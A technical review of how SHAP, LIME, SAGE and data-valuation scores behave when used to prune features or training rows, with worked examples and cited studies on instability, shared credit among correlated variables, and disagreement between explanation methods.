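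Fryer and colleagues simulated three independent variables, X1, X2 and X3. The outcome was their sum plus noise, and a fourth variable, Z, was their sum plus separate noise. Z adds no information about the outcome once X1, X2 and X3 are known, so the Markov boundary is the three X variables. They trained XGBoost on a million simulated rows, and mean absolute SHAP was 1.4 for Z and 1.1 for each X variable.

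Keeping the top three therefore means keeping Z and dropping one of the X variables. In this simulation the outcome has a variance of 16. The three X variables leave 4 of that unexplained, whereas Z and two X variables leave 6. The best possible predictor would ignore Z, but the trees probably relied on it because one split on Z captures some of the information that would otherwise require splits on all three X variables. SAGE ranked the variables correctly, scoring Z at 1 and each X at 4.

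In a second simulation, X1 was a code with four values, each of which almost determined two yes-or-no variables, X2 and X3. The outcome depended only on X2 and X3. When X2 and X3 each had a 5% chance of error, mean absolute SHAP was 1.43 for X1, 0.50 for X2 and 0.40 for X3. The SAGE values were 0.0003 for X1 and about 0.08 for each of the other two. The SHAP ranking was wrong when the code predicted X2 and X3 well, roughly when the error rate was below 20% or above 80%. The location code in the soybean competition data may be a similar case.

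SAGE ranked the variables correctly in both Markov-boundary simulations but not in the secret-holder one. So measuring prediction error instead of predictions helps, but it doesn't remove the problems caused by averaging.

### Near-copies share the credit

Sensor data often contain several versions of the same measurement. Suppose soil moisture is the strongest predictor in a table and appears in five columns, from probes a few inches apart. If the model relies on all five equally, each might have a mean absolute SHAP of 0.2, while planting date, an unrelated variable, has 0.3. A cutoff of 0.25 would keep planting date and delete all five moisture columns, even though their scores add up to 1.0.

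The equal split follows from one of the properties that make Shapley values attractive. Two variables that contribute equally to every subset must get equal scores. As Fryer and colleagues note, strongly correlated variables therefore get roughly the same credit, even though one of them is redundant for selection. The scores correctly indicate that the model could lose any one of the moisture columns, but not that it could lose all five.

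A team can avoid this by deleting one column at a time, retraining, and recomputing the scores. After the first deletion, the remaining four moisture columns would each score 0.25 and reach the cutoff. The team could also score the five columns as a group.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) works out how different types of model divide the credit between near-copies. Random forests tend to even it out, while the lasso gives it all to one copy. Boosted trees, such as those built by XGBoost, give more to whichever copy they use first. If two copies have a correlation of ρ, the one used first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, which is about 5 times as much at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99. This formula assumes that a variable's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it, so the ratios may differ in practice.

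In boosted trees, at least one copy may then survive the cutoff, but which one can depend on the random seed. Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such variables can always reflect the individual model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and order every pair. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models with different seeds and average the SHAP scores. This makes the ranking stable and gives interchangeable variables equal scores. But it can bring back the original problem for a team with a fixed cutoff, because averaging spreads credit evenly over the near-copies, which is how all five moisture columns came to score 0.2.

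### How much the selection changes with new data

If a low SHAP score showed that a variable could be dropped, roughly the same variables should score low each time the analysis is repeated. Researchers often test this with bootstrap samples, which they make by drawing rows at random, with replacement, from the original data.

Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, trained XGBoost on 100 bootstrap samples of synthetic data with six relevant variables. They kept the six highest-scoring variables under each of SHAP, SAGE and Shapley effects, a related method that scores variables over the whole dataset. A stability of 1 would mean that a method selected the same six variables in every sample.

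| Cases in the rarer class, per variable | SHAP | SAGE | Shapley effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The three methods almost never found the correct six variables with the smaller number of cases. With the larger number, SAGE and Shapley effects usually found them, but SHAP rarely did. The models averaged an AUC of 1.0 throughout, so checking predictive accuracy would not have revealed the wrong selections. Wallsberger and colleagues used only four synthetic datasets, two of them for XGBoost, and they call for tests with more correlation, noise and missing values.

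SHAP-based selections also vary on real data. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) selected 100 codes from health records to predict opioid use disorder. Across bootstrap samples, the SHAP-based lists had an average overlap of 0.765, equivalent to two lists sharing about 87 codes. Two other methods reached 0.983 and 0.950, so the instability did not come from the data alone. Elastic net, a regression method related to the lasso, was less stable than SHAP, at 0.689.

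The stability of the ranking also depends on the type of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* retrained its models with different random seeds and compared the five highest-ranked variables. The overlap was 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree ensemble, but 0.38 for a basic neural network, which means that two of its top-five lists would typically share about three variables. The average overlap between different types of model was 0.44. The tree ensembles were less consistent further down the list, because many of the 47 variables had scores near zero and their order was mostly noise. A team that deletes the ten lowest-ranked variables may therefore delete a different ten after retraining. This does little harm if all the low-scoring variables are useless, but the team can't establish that from the ranking.

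A variable that ranks high in one model can also rank far lower in another. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) examined a group of models trained on data from the Framingham heart study. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two highest-ranked variables in one model but were at the bottom in some of the others. The two measurements are correlated, so a model can use one in place of the other, which may explain part of the change.

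Xiang and colleagues use this variation to build a new score. They retrain the model on many bootstrap samples and add up each variable's absolute SHAP values in each run. Their RoSHAP score is:

(1 − P₀) × m² / s

P₀ is the share of runs in which the variable's total is zero, m is the median of the nonzero totals, and s is the standard deviation. A variable scores high if the models use it often, heavily and consistently. In the simulation where a single run gave the strongest signal a score of zero, RoSHAP ranked that signal first after 1,000 runs, and eight of the ten real signals ranked in the top 12. Ten runs also put eight in the top 12, though the weakest signal fell to 317th. Repeated runs can recover a signal that one model missed, but they would not stop near-copies from splitting their credit.

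### The dispute over irrelevant variables

Huang and Marques-Silva first argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that even exact Shapley values can give more importance to irrelevant variables than to relevant ones, so better sampling would not help.

Their definition of relevance comes from logic. For a given case, they look for sets of variables that, when held at their current values, guarantee the model's prediction whatever values the other variables take. They keep only the minimal sets, from which no variable can be removed without losing the guarantee. A variable is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

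One of their example models has three yes-or-no variables. If the first is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the other two. If the first is 0, the output ranges from 0 to 3 depending on the others. When the first variable is 1 and the others are 0, the first guarantees the output by itself, so the other two are irrelevant. But if all eight combinations are equally likely, the first variable has the SHAP value closest to zero in this case, at −0.04, compared with −0.17 for the second and −0.29 for the third.

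*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such misrankings occur for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables above a very small minimum. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines two published decision trees. An irrelevant variable outscored a relevant one in 151 of 768 possible cases for a tree that diagnoses meningitis, and in 82 of 486 for a tree that judges ripeness.

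Huang and Marques-Silva reject the objection that SHAP was never meant to measure this kind of relevance. The objection arises because SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, and in the three-variable example the second and third variables do affect that average when the first is unknown. Huang and Marques-Silva say they cannot see how a score could avoid misleading people if it gave zero to the one variable that settles the prediction and larger scores to variables with no role in it. They add that flipping the prediction with the fewest possible changes never requires changing an irrelevant variable. They also quote earlier advocates of Shapley values, who promised that a variable with no influence on a prediction would get a score of zero.

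The reply works well against people who read SHAP scores as a list of reasons for a prediction. It works less well against people who read them literally, as shares of the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction, because the scores do add up to that difference.

The dispute matters less for pruning than it may seem, because relevance in this sense is defined for a single prediction. The second and third variables determine the output whenever the first is 0, so deleting them because they were irrelevant to one case would damage the model's predictions in those other cases. A variable that is irrelevant to every possible prediction could safely be dropped from this model, since changing it would never change the output, but it might still contribute to a better model.

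### Selection rules from 2026

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) keeps Shapley's subsets but takes a variable's smallest contribution across them instead of its average. It measures each contribution by how much the variable improves prediction, so the calculation uses the outcome directly.

In their example, X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome, so only X3 is needed once all three are known. The Shapley values of X1, X2 and X3 are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, which means the two redundant variables still get credit. MinShap uses each variable's smallest contribution instead, which is 0 for X1 and X2 and 1 for X3, so it keeps only X3. MinShap would also solve the taxicab game, where players 1 and 2 add nothing once player 3 is present.

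MinShap depends on a condition called null monotonicity, which requires that a variable that adds nothing to one set of variables also adds nothing to any larger set. The secret-holder game violates this condition, because player 1 adds 0 alone but 3 alongside player 2. Every player's smallest contribution in that game is 0, so MinShap would discard all three. It could also discard every copy of a duplicated variable, since each copy adds nothing once another is present. The five moisture columns would still be at risk for this reason.

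In simulations with 3,000 rows and 20 variables, MinShap was more accurate than the three other selection methods that Zheng and Raskutti tested, and its selections usually overlapped more with one another than those of the two methods designed for nonlinear data. It did less well when samples were small or many variables truly affected the outcome. On California house prices, using a random forest, it kept three of the eight variables and had a mean squared error of 0.346. A method that kept seven had a lower error, 0.320.

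Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection*, use the smallest contribution differently. They set a threshold at 95% of the full model's score on held-out validation data. They call a variable harmful if adding it to some subset takes the model from above the threshold to below it. They delete all the harmful variables together, but only if the smaller model's validation score stays within a small margin of the full model's.

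Their results also contain some of the best evidence for the ordinary SHAP rule. They tested it by deleting the same number of variables as their own method did, starting from the bottom of a mean absolute SHAP ranking. On Madelon, a dataset made up mostly of irrelevant variables, they removed an average of 44 of the 100 variables under study. The AUC on fresh data was 0.799 with the SHAP rule, 0.792 with their own method, 0.788 with no deletions and 0.714 with random deletions. On Abalone, a small shellfish dataset, the SHAP rule and their method were again almost equal, and both beat random deletion. On each of the other four datasets, they removed less than one variable on average, and the choice of method made almost no difference.

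No method was significantly better than the others across the six datasets, so a low SHAP score can be a good guide to which columns to delete when a table contains many useless ones. But Shi and Zhao's validation test had already determined how many variables to remove, which helped the SHAP rule in this comparison. A team that picks its own k or cutoff doesn't have that safeguard.

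## What an explanation of the pruned model cannot show

An explanation of a model trained after pruning can be completely faithful to that model and still not show what was lost in the deletion. When columns are deleted, this follows from how SHAP values are calculated. When rows are deleted, the deletion can also change the data that the team uses to explain and test the model.

### Deleted columns

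SHAP values account for the whole difference between a prediction and the average prediction, whether the model is good or bad. After pruning, SHAP therefore divides that difference among the remaining variables and gives the deleted ones no score.

Suppose yield depends only on rainfall. Both are measured as departures from their averages, scaled so that yield equals rainfall and rainfall has a variance of 1. The table also has a soil-moisture reading, which is rainfall plus random noise with a variance of 1. A model trained on both columns predicts yield perfectly from rainfall and ignores soil moisture.

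The team then deletes the rainfall feature. If rainfall and the noise both follow a bell curve, the best possible prediction is half the soil-moisture reading. The refitted model explains half the variance in yield, whereas the old one explained all of it.

A field with rainfall of 2 and a soil-moisture reading of 1 has a yield of 2, but the new model predicts 0.5. SHAP gives soil moisture +0.5, which is the whole gap between the prediction and the average of zero. The explanation is complete, although the prediction is 1.5 too low. LIME, run without bins, would also be correct in returning a slope of 0.5 for soil moisture.

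Soil moisture now has 100% of the importance, as rainfall did before, and an agronomist would readily accept that it matters to yield. A careful agronomist might ask why rainfall is missing. The team could correctly answer that soil moisture already reflects rainfall, but the soil moisture reading is half rainfall and half noise.

In real data, too, a variable's importance depends on which other columns are present. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) studied loan applications from the credit-scoring company FICO. They measured how much scrambling a variable increased the error of each model in the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict about equally well. The percentage of an applicant's accounts carrying a balance looked clearly important when it was the only column, but the range of its importance included zero once they added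 other columns. Pruning can therefore make a variable look essential only because the team deleted the columns that made it unnecessary.

Donnelly and colleagues also offer a way to reason about columns that nobody collected. For each value of the missing variable, the true relationship is some function of the remaining columns. The analyst assumes a maximum error rate for all these functions. The set of models within that error rate then includes all of them, so the true importance lies between the lowest and highest importance in the set, after allowing for sampling error and for differences between groups.

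They applied this to a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies, which had stayed important when they added other columns. The best model had an error rate of 29%. If the analyst allowed up to 32%, the set of acceptable models already included one that didn't depend on the purchased score, so an uncollected variable might replace it. The method's weakness is that the analyst has to guess the maximum error rate. A team that pruned its own table doesn't need to guess, because it still has the deleted columns and can train a model with them.

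A variable that becomes important after a deletion may be a cause of the outcome rather than a substitute for what was deleted. *Trying to Outrun Causality with Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a variable X affects the outcome through another variable. A linear regression and a neural network both assigned X appropriate importance only after the researchers removed that intermediate variable and one other. The random forest's Shapley values remained hard to interpret. In every case, the deletion caused the change in X's score, and a reader could not tell from the score alone whether X was a cause or a substitute.

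### Scoring a column that the model no longer has

A deleted variable usually receives no score, but observational SHAP can give one to a variable the model never uses if the analyst keeps its column for the explanation. This happened with body mass index in the health-survey example. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found that including body mass index also lowered the relative importance of the other variables. They suggest using observational SHAP in this way to detect bias in models that exclude a sensitive variable but still depend on it through correlated ones. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) describes the same use for Cohort Shapley, a related method that avoids impossible combinations of values.

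Putting rainfall back for the explanation only, however, doesn't show how much its deletion changed the prediction. Observational SHAP gives rainfall a score equal to a quarter of its value, and soil moisture gets the rest of the prediction. For the field with rainfall of 2 and soil moisture of 1, rainfall gets +0.5 and soil moisture gets 0. The agronomist might be even happier with this explanation, although the model doesn't use rainfall. The scores still sum to 0.5, so they don't show the 1.5 that was lost when rainfall was deleted.

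### Deleted rows

Deleting rows leaves every column in place, but the model learns from different cases and so may predict differently. SHAP's background data often come from the training set, in which case the average prediction changes too. If the team also prunes the rows used for testing or explanation, it averages errors and scores over different cases.

Suppose a yield table has 950 rows from ordinary seasons and 50 from droughts, and a pruning algorithm removes 40 of the drought rows as outliers. The squared errors below are averages on test data, and the full test set has the same mix of seasons as the unpruned table.

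| Mean squared error | Ordinary rows | Drought rows | Full test set | Test set pruned in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.24 | – |
| After pruning | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.40 | 1.08 |

The new model does a little better in ordinary seasons, perhaps because it was fitted to fewer droughts. In droughts its error is four and a half times the old model's, which raises the error on the full test set by 13%. But a team that prunes the whole table before setting aside test data also removes four fifths of the droughts from its test set, so it sees the error fall from 1.24 to 1.08, an apparent improvement of 13%.

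SHAP rankings can shift for the same reason. Suppose irrigation has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.2 in ordinary seasons and 3 in droughts. Its score is 0.34 over the original 1,000 rows and 0.23 over the remaining 960, even with the same model and background data. An agronomist would probably find the lower score reasonable, since irrigation matters less in ordinary seasons. This kind of loss can be larger when more data is removed, and Franics and Darr (2025) cut their dataset by up to 71% in the soybean study, *Multivariate Temporal Regression at Scale*.

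### Scores for rows

SHAP can't show which rows are safe to delete, because it scores how much each column contributes to a row's prediction, not how the row affects training. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these two tasks feature attribution and data attribution. Suppose the same drought plot appears twice in the training data. Its predicted yield may be far below average, which gives it large SHAP values, but deleting one copy may make no difference to the model.

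Methods that put a value on each training row are known as data valuation. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, describe the simplest, called leave-one-out. If U is a measure of model performance, such as accuracy, the value of row i is:

Vᵢ = U(model trained on all rows) − U(model trained on all rows except i)

Retraining once per row usually takes too much compute. Influence functions approximate the result by estimating how the model would respond to a tiny change in the row's weight, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. Data Shapley applies Shapley's formula with training rows as the players and model performance as the payoff. Data Banzhaf is similar but weights the subsets of rows differently.

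Row scores have much the same problem as the scores of the five soil-moisture columns, which all fell below the cutoff because the columns shared credit. Brajovic and colleagues built an example with eight training rows in four clusters of three, two, two and one. The model classifies a cluster's test cases correctly as long as at least one training row from that cluster remains. Leave-one-out therefore gives zero value to every row except the one alone in its cluster.

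Data Shapley divides each cluster's value equally among its rows. If the clusters matter equally, the three rows in the largest cluster score lowest, so a team that deletes the lowest-scoring rows first will remove all three. Accuracy drops when the third is deleted. It would be better to keep one row from every cluster for as long as possible.

Brajovic and colleagues found a similar collapse on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Deleting the images with the lowest Data Banzhaf values beat random deletion until about half the images were gone. Beyond that point, deletion based on values estimated from 10,000 trained models did much worse than random deletion, while deletion based on rougher estimates from 1,000 models still did slightly better.

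The choice of U also affects the values of rare cases. In the cluster example, if the test set has the same mix of clusters as the training set, every row gets the same Data Shapley value, so a drought row counts no more than an ordinary one, however rare droughts are. In real data, a rare row may get a lower value. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) reports that a common approximation to Data Shapley often gave low values to underrepresented groups, such as people with more children in one dataset. Deleting low-value rows would then remove a larger share of those groups than of others. The same paper includes credit-data results in which removing rows made a model fairer by sex and age, so the effect depends on the data and the method.

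### Which rows pruning removes

Many pruning methods instead score how difficult each row is for a preliminary model. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five such scores and five rules for using them on ten image and text datasets. One was Waterbirds, in which 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A model can do well on average by relying on the background, but it will then fail on waterbirds shown against land.

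The researchers kept 40% of the training images and measured the model's lowest accuracy across the combinations of bird and background. They scored each image's difficulty as the distance between a preliminary model's predicted probabilities and the true label.

| Images kept | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA hair |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest 40% | 30.2% | 79.0% |
| Random 40% | 58.2% | 58.9% |
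| Most difficult 40% | 74.6% | 38.3% |

The easy Waterbirds images mostly showed birds against their usual backgrounds, so keeping them discarded the exceptions. The order reversed for CelebA hair, a dataset of face photographs, so keeping the difficult images is no guarantee either. Keeping the difficult images also failed on several datasets when the researchers kept very few images. With so few, keeping the easiest images often gave high average accuracy, but the worst group did worse than under random selection.

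Deleting outliers from a table is similar to keeping the easy cases. Dharmasiri and colleagues note that difficulty scores tend to be high for both rare and mislabelled examples. An algorithm that removes rows with large errors may therefore remove the record of a real drought along with a faulty sensor reading. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) contrasts methods that favour difficult rows with methods that try to spread the kept rows across the data. Both kinds change the distribution that the model learns from.

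An earlier study, *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024), shows how misleading average accuracy can be. It tested Dynamic Uncertainty, a pruning method that keeps images whose predictions vary during training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, this method had arguably the best average accuracy of those compared for one type of network. Yet when it kept 10% of the images, it removed some classes entirely. It tended to cut most heavily from classes that the model trained on all the images already classified poorly.

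Vysogorets and colleagues use a small mathematical model to work out how many rows each class needs. Two equally common classes are centred on −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, and the classifier separates them with a single cutoff. The cutoff with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Randomly pruning each class so that twice as many rows remain from the wide one moves the cutoff, and both error rates become 9.1%. The average error rises only from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

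The random choice within each class is essential. They also tried deleting the rows closest to each class's centre, which removes more of the narrow class, but the cutoff barely moved, so the wide class gained little. Their method, DRoP, sets each class's quota from its error rate on validation data and then prunes at random within the class.

Row pruning can help rare groups. *RCAP* (2026), a class-aware pruning method, beat training on the full data in worst-group accuracy on three image datasets, even after removing 90% of the images. It mainly removed majority cases, which left a more balanced training set. *PARIS* (2025), a method for predicting extreme events, estimates how deleting each row would change the validation error. It did especially well on severe, rare events with only 25% of the original data. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) reports that pruning for the best overall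 accuracy conflicts with pruning for the best average accuracy per class, so a team has to decide which it wants.

Rainfall could rank first in the SHAP ranking whether the pruning rule keeps drought records or discards them. To find out which happened, a team has to look at the deleted rows and at the model's errors on rare cases.

### How explanations move when the training data change

Even distant rows can affect the explanation of an ordinary case. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) simulated patients in three groups, A, B and C, with two measurements each. They explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, then changed the rule that produced outcomes in group C and trained a new model. The rule around the group A patient stayed the same. SHAP gave both measurements positive scores before the change, but afterwards the first score was higher and the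 second was negative. The results were much the same when they explained the exact rules instead of trained networks.

LIME's scores for this patient changed less, but that doesn't show that LIME is more accurate in general. In another of the researchers' tests, it gave substantial weight to a variable that had no effect on the outcome. The SHAP result matters for row pruning. If deleting droughts changes a model's predictions for dry conditions, the SHAP values of ordinary plots may change too, because SHAP includes those predictions in its averages.

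Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, made a comparison close to row pruning. They trained pairs of neural networks, with the same random starting weights, to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median. One network in each pair was trained on data from before 2012 and the other on data from all years. On average, 61% of a test case's top five KernelSHAP variables appeared in both networks' lists with the same sign, compared with 59% for LIME. All five variables and their signs matched in only 5% of cases for KernelSHAP and 6% for LIME.

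The compared networks had similar accuracy, so a large change in the explanation did not mean a large loss in performance. Stronger penalties on large weights and smoother functions inside the network made explanations more stable. The same deletion could therefore change explanations by different amounts, depending on a team's training settings.

### Comparing explanations before and after pruning

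Explaining both the old and the new model shows some of what a single explanation misses. In the rainfall example, soil moisture's mean absolute SHAP rises from 0 to 0.56 when the team deletes rainfall, so the new model relies on soil moisture in its place. In the drought example, the team could explain both models on the same 50 drought plots. If irrigation's score on those plots fell from 3 to 0.2, the new model would have stopped relying especially heavily on irrigation in droughts, which could help explain why its drought error rose.

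The comparison is fair only if both models are explained on the same cases, with the same background data and the same version of SHAP. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) shows how much the version can matter. For a single house-price model, interventional SHAP gave great weight to a building's grade, while observational SHAP emphasised its floor area.

The team also needs to know how much the scores change when it retrains the model without deleting anything. Caraker and colleagues found that retraining with a new random seed reverses the ranking of two interchangeable, correlated variables half the time. If soil moisture and humidity swap ranks after pruning, the team should check whether they also swap when it retrains the original model with a new seed.

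A change can be too large to be noise without being harmful. Suppose the second column had been an exact copy of rainfall instead of a noisy soil-moisture reading, and the first model had ignored it. Deleting the original rainfall column would have raised the copy's mean absolute SHAP from 0 to 0.80. That is a larger increase than soil moisture's, but the predictions would have been just as good as before.

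Unchanged SHAP values don't prove that pruning was safe either. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a team balances its data by keeping every sick patient and a random ninth of the healthy ones. A model that learns the new proportions perfectly will multiply everyone's predicted odds of disease by nine. A patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a true risk of 50% gets 90%. On the log-odds scale, every prediction rises by the same amount, and so does the average, so SHAP values computed with the same background data don't change.

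In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured this kind of damage on five datasets. Randomly deleting majority cases raised the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.052 to 0.186. F1, a common accuracy score for the rarer class, improved slightly, so a team that checked only F1 would have approved the deletion. In the most unbalanced dataset, the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395, mainly because only about 50 training rows were left.

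Liu compared SHAP rankings only for SMOTE, a method that adds artificial minority cases instead of deleting majority ones, and only on one credit dataset. The rankings before and after SMOTE had a correlation of 0.96, so they did not reveal that the gap between probabilities and frequencies on that dataset had grown slightly, from 0.093 to 0.100.

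## Where SHAP and LIME, and local and global explanations, disagree

Whether two explanations agree depends partly on how a team measures agreement, and on whether it compares explanations of single cases or averages over many. Liu's credit study, for example, compared two SHAP rankings by their correlation, which can be high even when the rankings have different variables at the top.

### What counts as disagreement

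Krishna, Han and colleagues named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used tools such as LIME and SHAP to explain individual predictions. Twenty-two almost always used several tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree.

Most of them (21) said that two explanations disagree if their top variables differ. Nineteen saw disagreement when a variable raises the prediction in one explanation and lowers it in the other. Eighteen also counted a different order among the top variables, and 16 counted a different order between two particular variables, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought the two tools' raw numbers were not comparable.

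Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose SHAP and LIME rank five variables for one soybean field as follows, with the sign of each score in brackets:

| Rank | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rainfall (+) | Rainfall (+) |
| 2 | Temperature (−) | Temperature (+) |
| 3 | Fertilizer (+) | Sunlight (−) |
| 4 | Humidity (+) | Fertilizer (+) |
| 5 | Sunlight (−) | Humidity (+) |

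The first four measures below use only the top four variables, and the last two use all five.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Variables on both lists | 3 of 4 (0.75) |
| Rank agreement | Variables on both lists at the same rank | 2 of 4 (0.50) |
| Sign agreement | Variables on both lists with the same sign | 2 of 4 (0.50) |
| Signed rank agreement | Variables on both lists with the same rank and sign | 1 of 4 (0.25) |
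| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of variables in the same order | 8 of 10 (0.80) |
| Rank correlation | Overall similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.70 |

The rank correlation is Spearman's, which for n variables is:

1 − 6 Σ d² / { n(n² − 1) }

Here d is the difference between a variable's two ranks. The differences are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120. Instead of feature agreement, some researchers use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared variables by the number that appear on either list. This gives 3/5, or 0.60. A team could therefore correctly describe these two explanations as 80% or 25% in agreement.

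Rank correlation can overstate agreement, especially when a model has many unimportant variables. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* found correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 between the average SHAP rankings of six models that predict whether a shipment goes by air, because most of the 47 variables had little importance in any of the models. The average overlap between the models' top five variables was only 0.44.

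Feature agreement can also overstate how similar two explanations are when there are few variables. If two tools each picked k of d variables at random, they would share a fraction k/d of their picks on average. Two random top fives would share half their variables on average if the model had 10 columns, but only 7% if it had 70. Pruning columns reduces d, so it can raise feature agreement without making the explanations more alike.

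### Comparisons across methods

Krishna and colleagues also measured how much LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods disagree. Gradient-based methods use the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. One test used a neural network that classified criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven variables. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the variables were negatively correlated for several defendants. Feature agreement, the overlap between two methods' top five variables, was higher, but any two sets of five chosen from seven variables share at least three. KernelSHAP's scores were exact in this test because it used all 128 subsets of the variables, so sampling error in SHAP cannot explain the disagreement.

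The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 variables. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. But when LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions of each photograph in an image dataset, they had a rank correlation of 0.90. The amount of disagreement therefore depends on the tools, the data, and what the tools treat as a variable.

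SHAP and LIME can give a feature opposite signs even when both describe the model correctly. The freight study applied both methods to one air shipment of 7,301 medical test kits to Nigeria. For most of the six models, SHAP gave the quantity a positive score and LIME gave it a negative one. The signs will differ if, for example, larger quantities make air transport less likely and this shipment is smaller than average. LIME then gives a negative slope, while SHAP gives a positive score. A measure of sign agreement would still count this as a conflict.

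### How practitioners settle conflicts

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, five pairs of explanations each for the defendant-risk network's predictions. When participants noticed a disagreement, they said which explanation, if either, they would rely on and why. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, but chose a method that multiplies each input by its gradient in only 7% of the disagreements that involved that method.

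A third of the reasons concerned the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recently its paper was published. In another 32%, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Of the 14 participants who had faced such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

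If a team uses intuition to discard the explanation that looks odd, a domain expert who later reviews the remaining one is more likely to approve of it, whether or not the pruning was sound.

### From single cases to averages

A local explanation and a global one can disagree even when the same tool produces both. Suppose SHAP gives field drainage a score of +5 or −5 bushels in the 5% of fields that flooded, depending on how well they drain, and zero in all the others. Planting density gets +0.5 or −0.5 in every field. The mean absolute SHAP values are:

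- Drainage: 0.05 × 5 = 0.25
- Planting density: 1 × 0.5 = 0.50

Planting density ranks first globally, although drainage matters ten times as much in every flooded field. A team that deletes columns scoring below 0.3 would lose drainage, the variable that matters most in floods. The ranking also depends on the kind of average. If the team squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root, drainage ranks first with 1.12, while planting density stays at 0.50.

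Averaging the scores with their signs would be worse, because positive and negative scores cancel, as they did for irrigation and fertilizer. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but the ranking then doesn't show direction. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that the usual global SHAP report ranks features by size, without a statistical summary of direction, uncertainty or stability.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found this loss of direction in a model that predicts loan defaults. Income had the third-highest mean absolute SHAP value. But across 100 applicants, its SHAP value had the more common sign only 53% of the time, so income raised the predicted risk about as often as it lowered it. Some of this variation is reasonable, since the effect of income can depend on the size of the loan. A credit officer who saw income near the top of the global list would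 learn that it mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered a particular applicant's predicted risk.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for individual sentences with averaged scores, using features inside a language model and 100 sentences. The researchers switched features off to measure their real effects, then checked how well each set of scores matched those effects. Across all features, the sentence's own scores did better. Among features active in the sentence, they no longer ranked importance better than the averaged scores, but they still predicted the direction of effects better. So averaging had lost real information about direction, while its poorer ranking came mostly from including inactive features.

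### Averaging LIME coefficients

Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) warn in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods* that a LIME explanation applies to one subject and cannot represent the whole model. Teams that want a global LIME ranking have to explain many cases and combine the coefficients, and the resulting ranking depends on LIME's settings.

Suppose a model predicts 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra bushels in the four quarters of the rainfall range, from driest to wettest. With its default bins and equal weights, LIME compares a field's own quarter with the other three, which gives coefficients of −2, −0.67, +0.67 and +2. Their signed average is zero, and the average of their absolute values is 1.33. Without bins, the slope is positive in every field, so the signed average is positive. A team that averages signed coefficients could conclude from the same model that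 rainfall has no effect or a clear positive one, depending on whether LIME used bins.

Pratama and Tseng compared a global SHAP ranking based on 100 applicants with a global LIME ranking based on 50. The two top tens shared eight variables, but two random top tens would share about six because the model had only 17 columns. The top threes shared one variable. LIME's highest-ranked variable, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP. Among the eight shared variables, SHAP and LIME ordered 20 of the 28 pairs the same way, which was not significantly better than chance.

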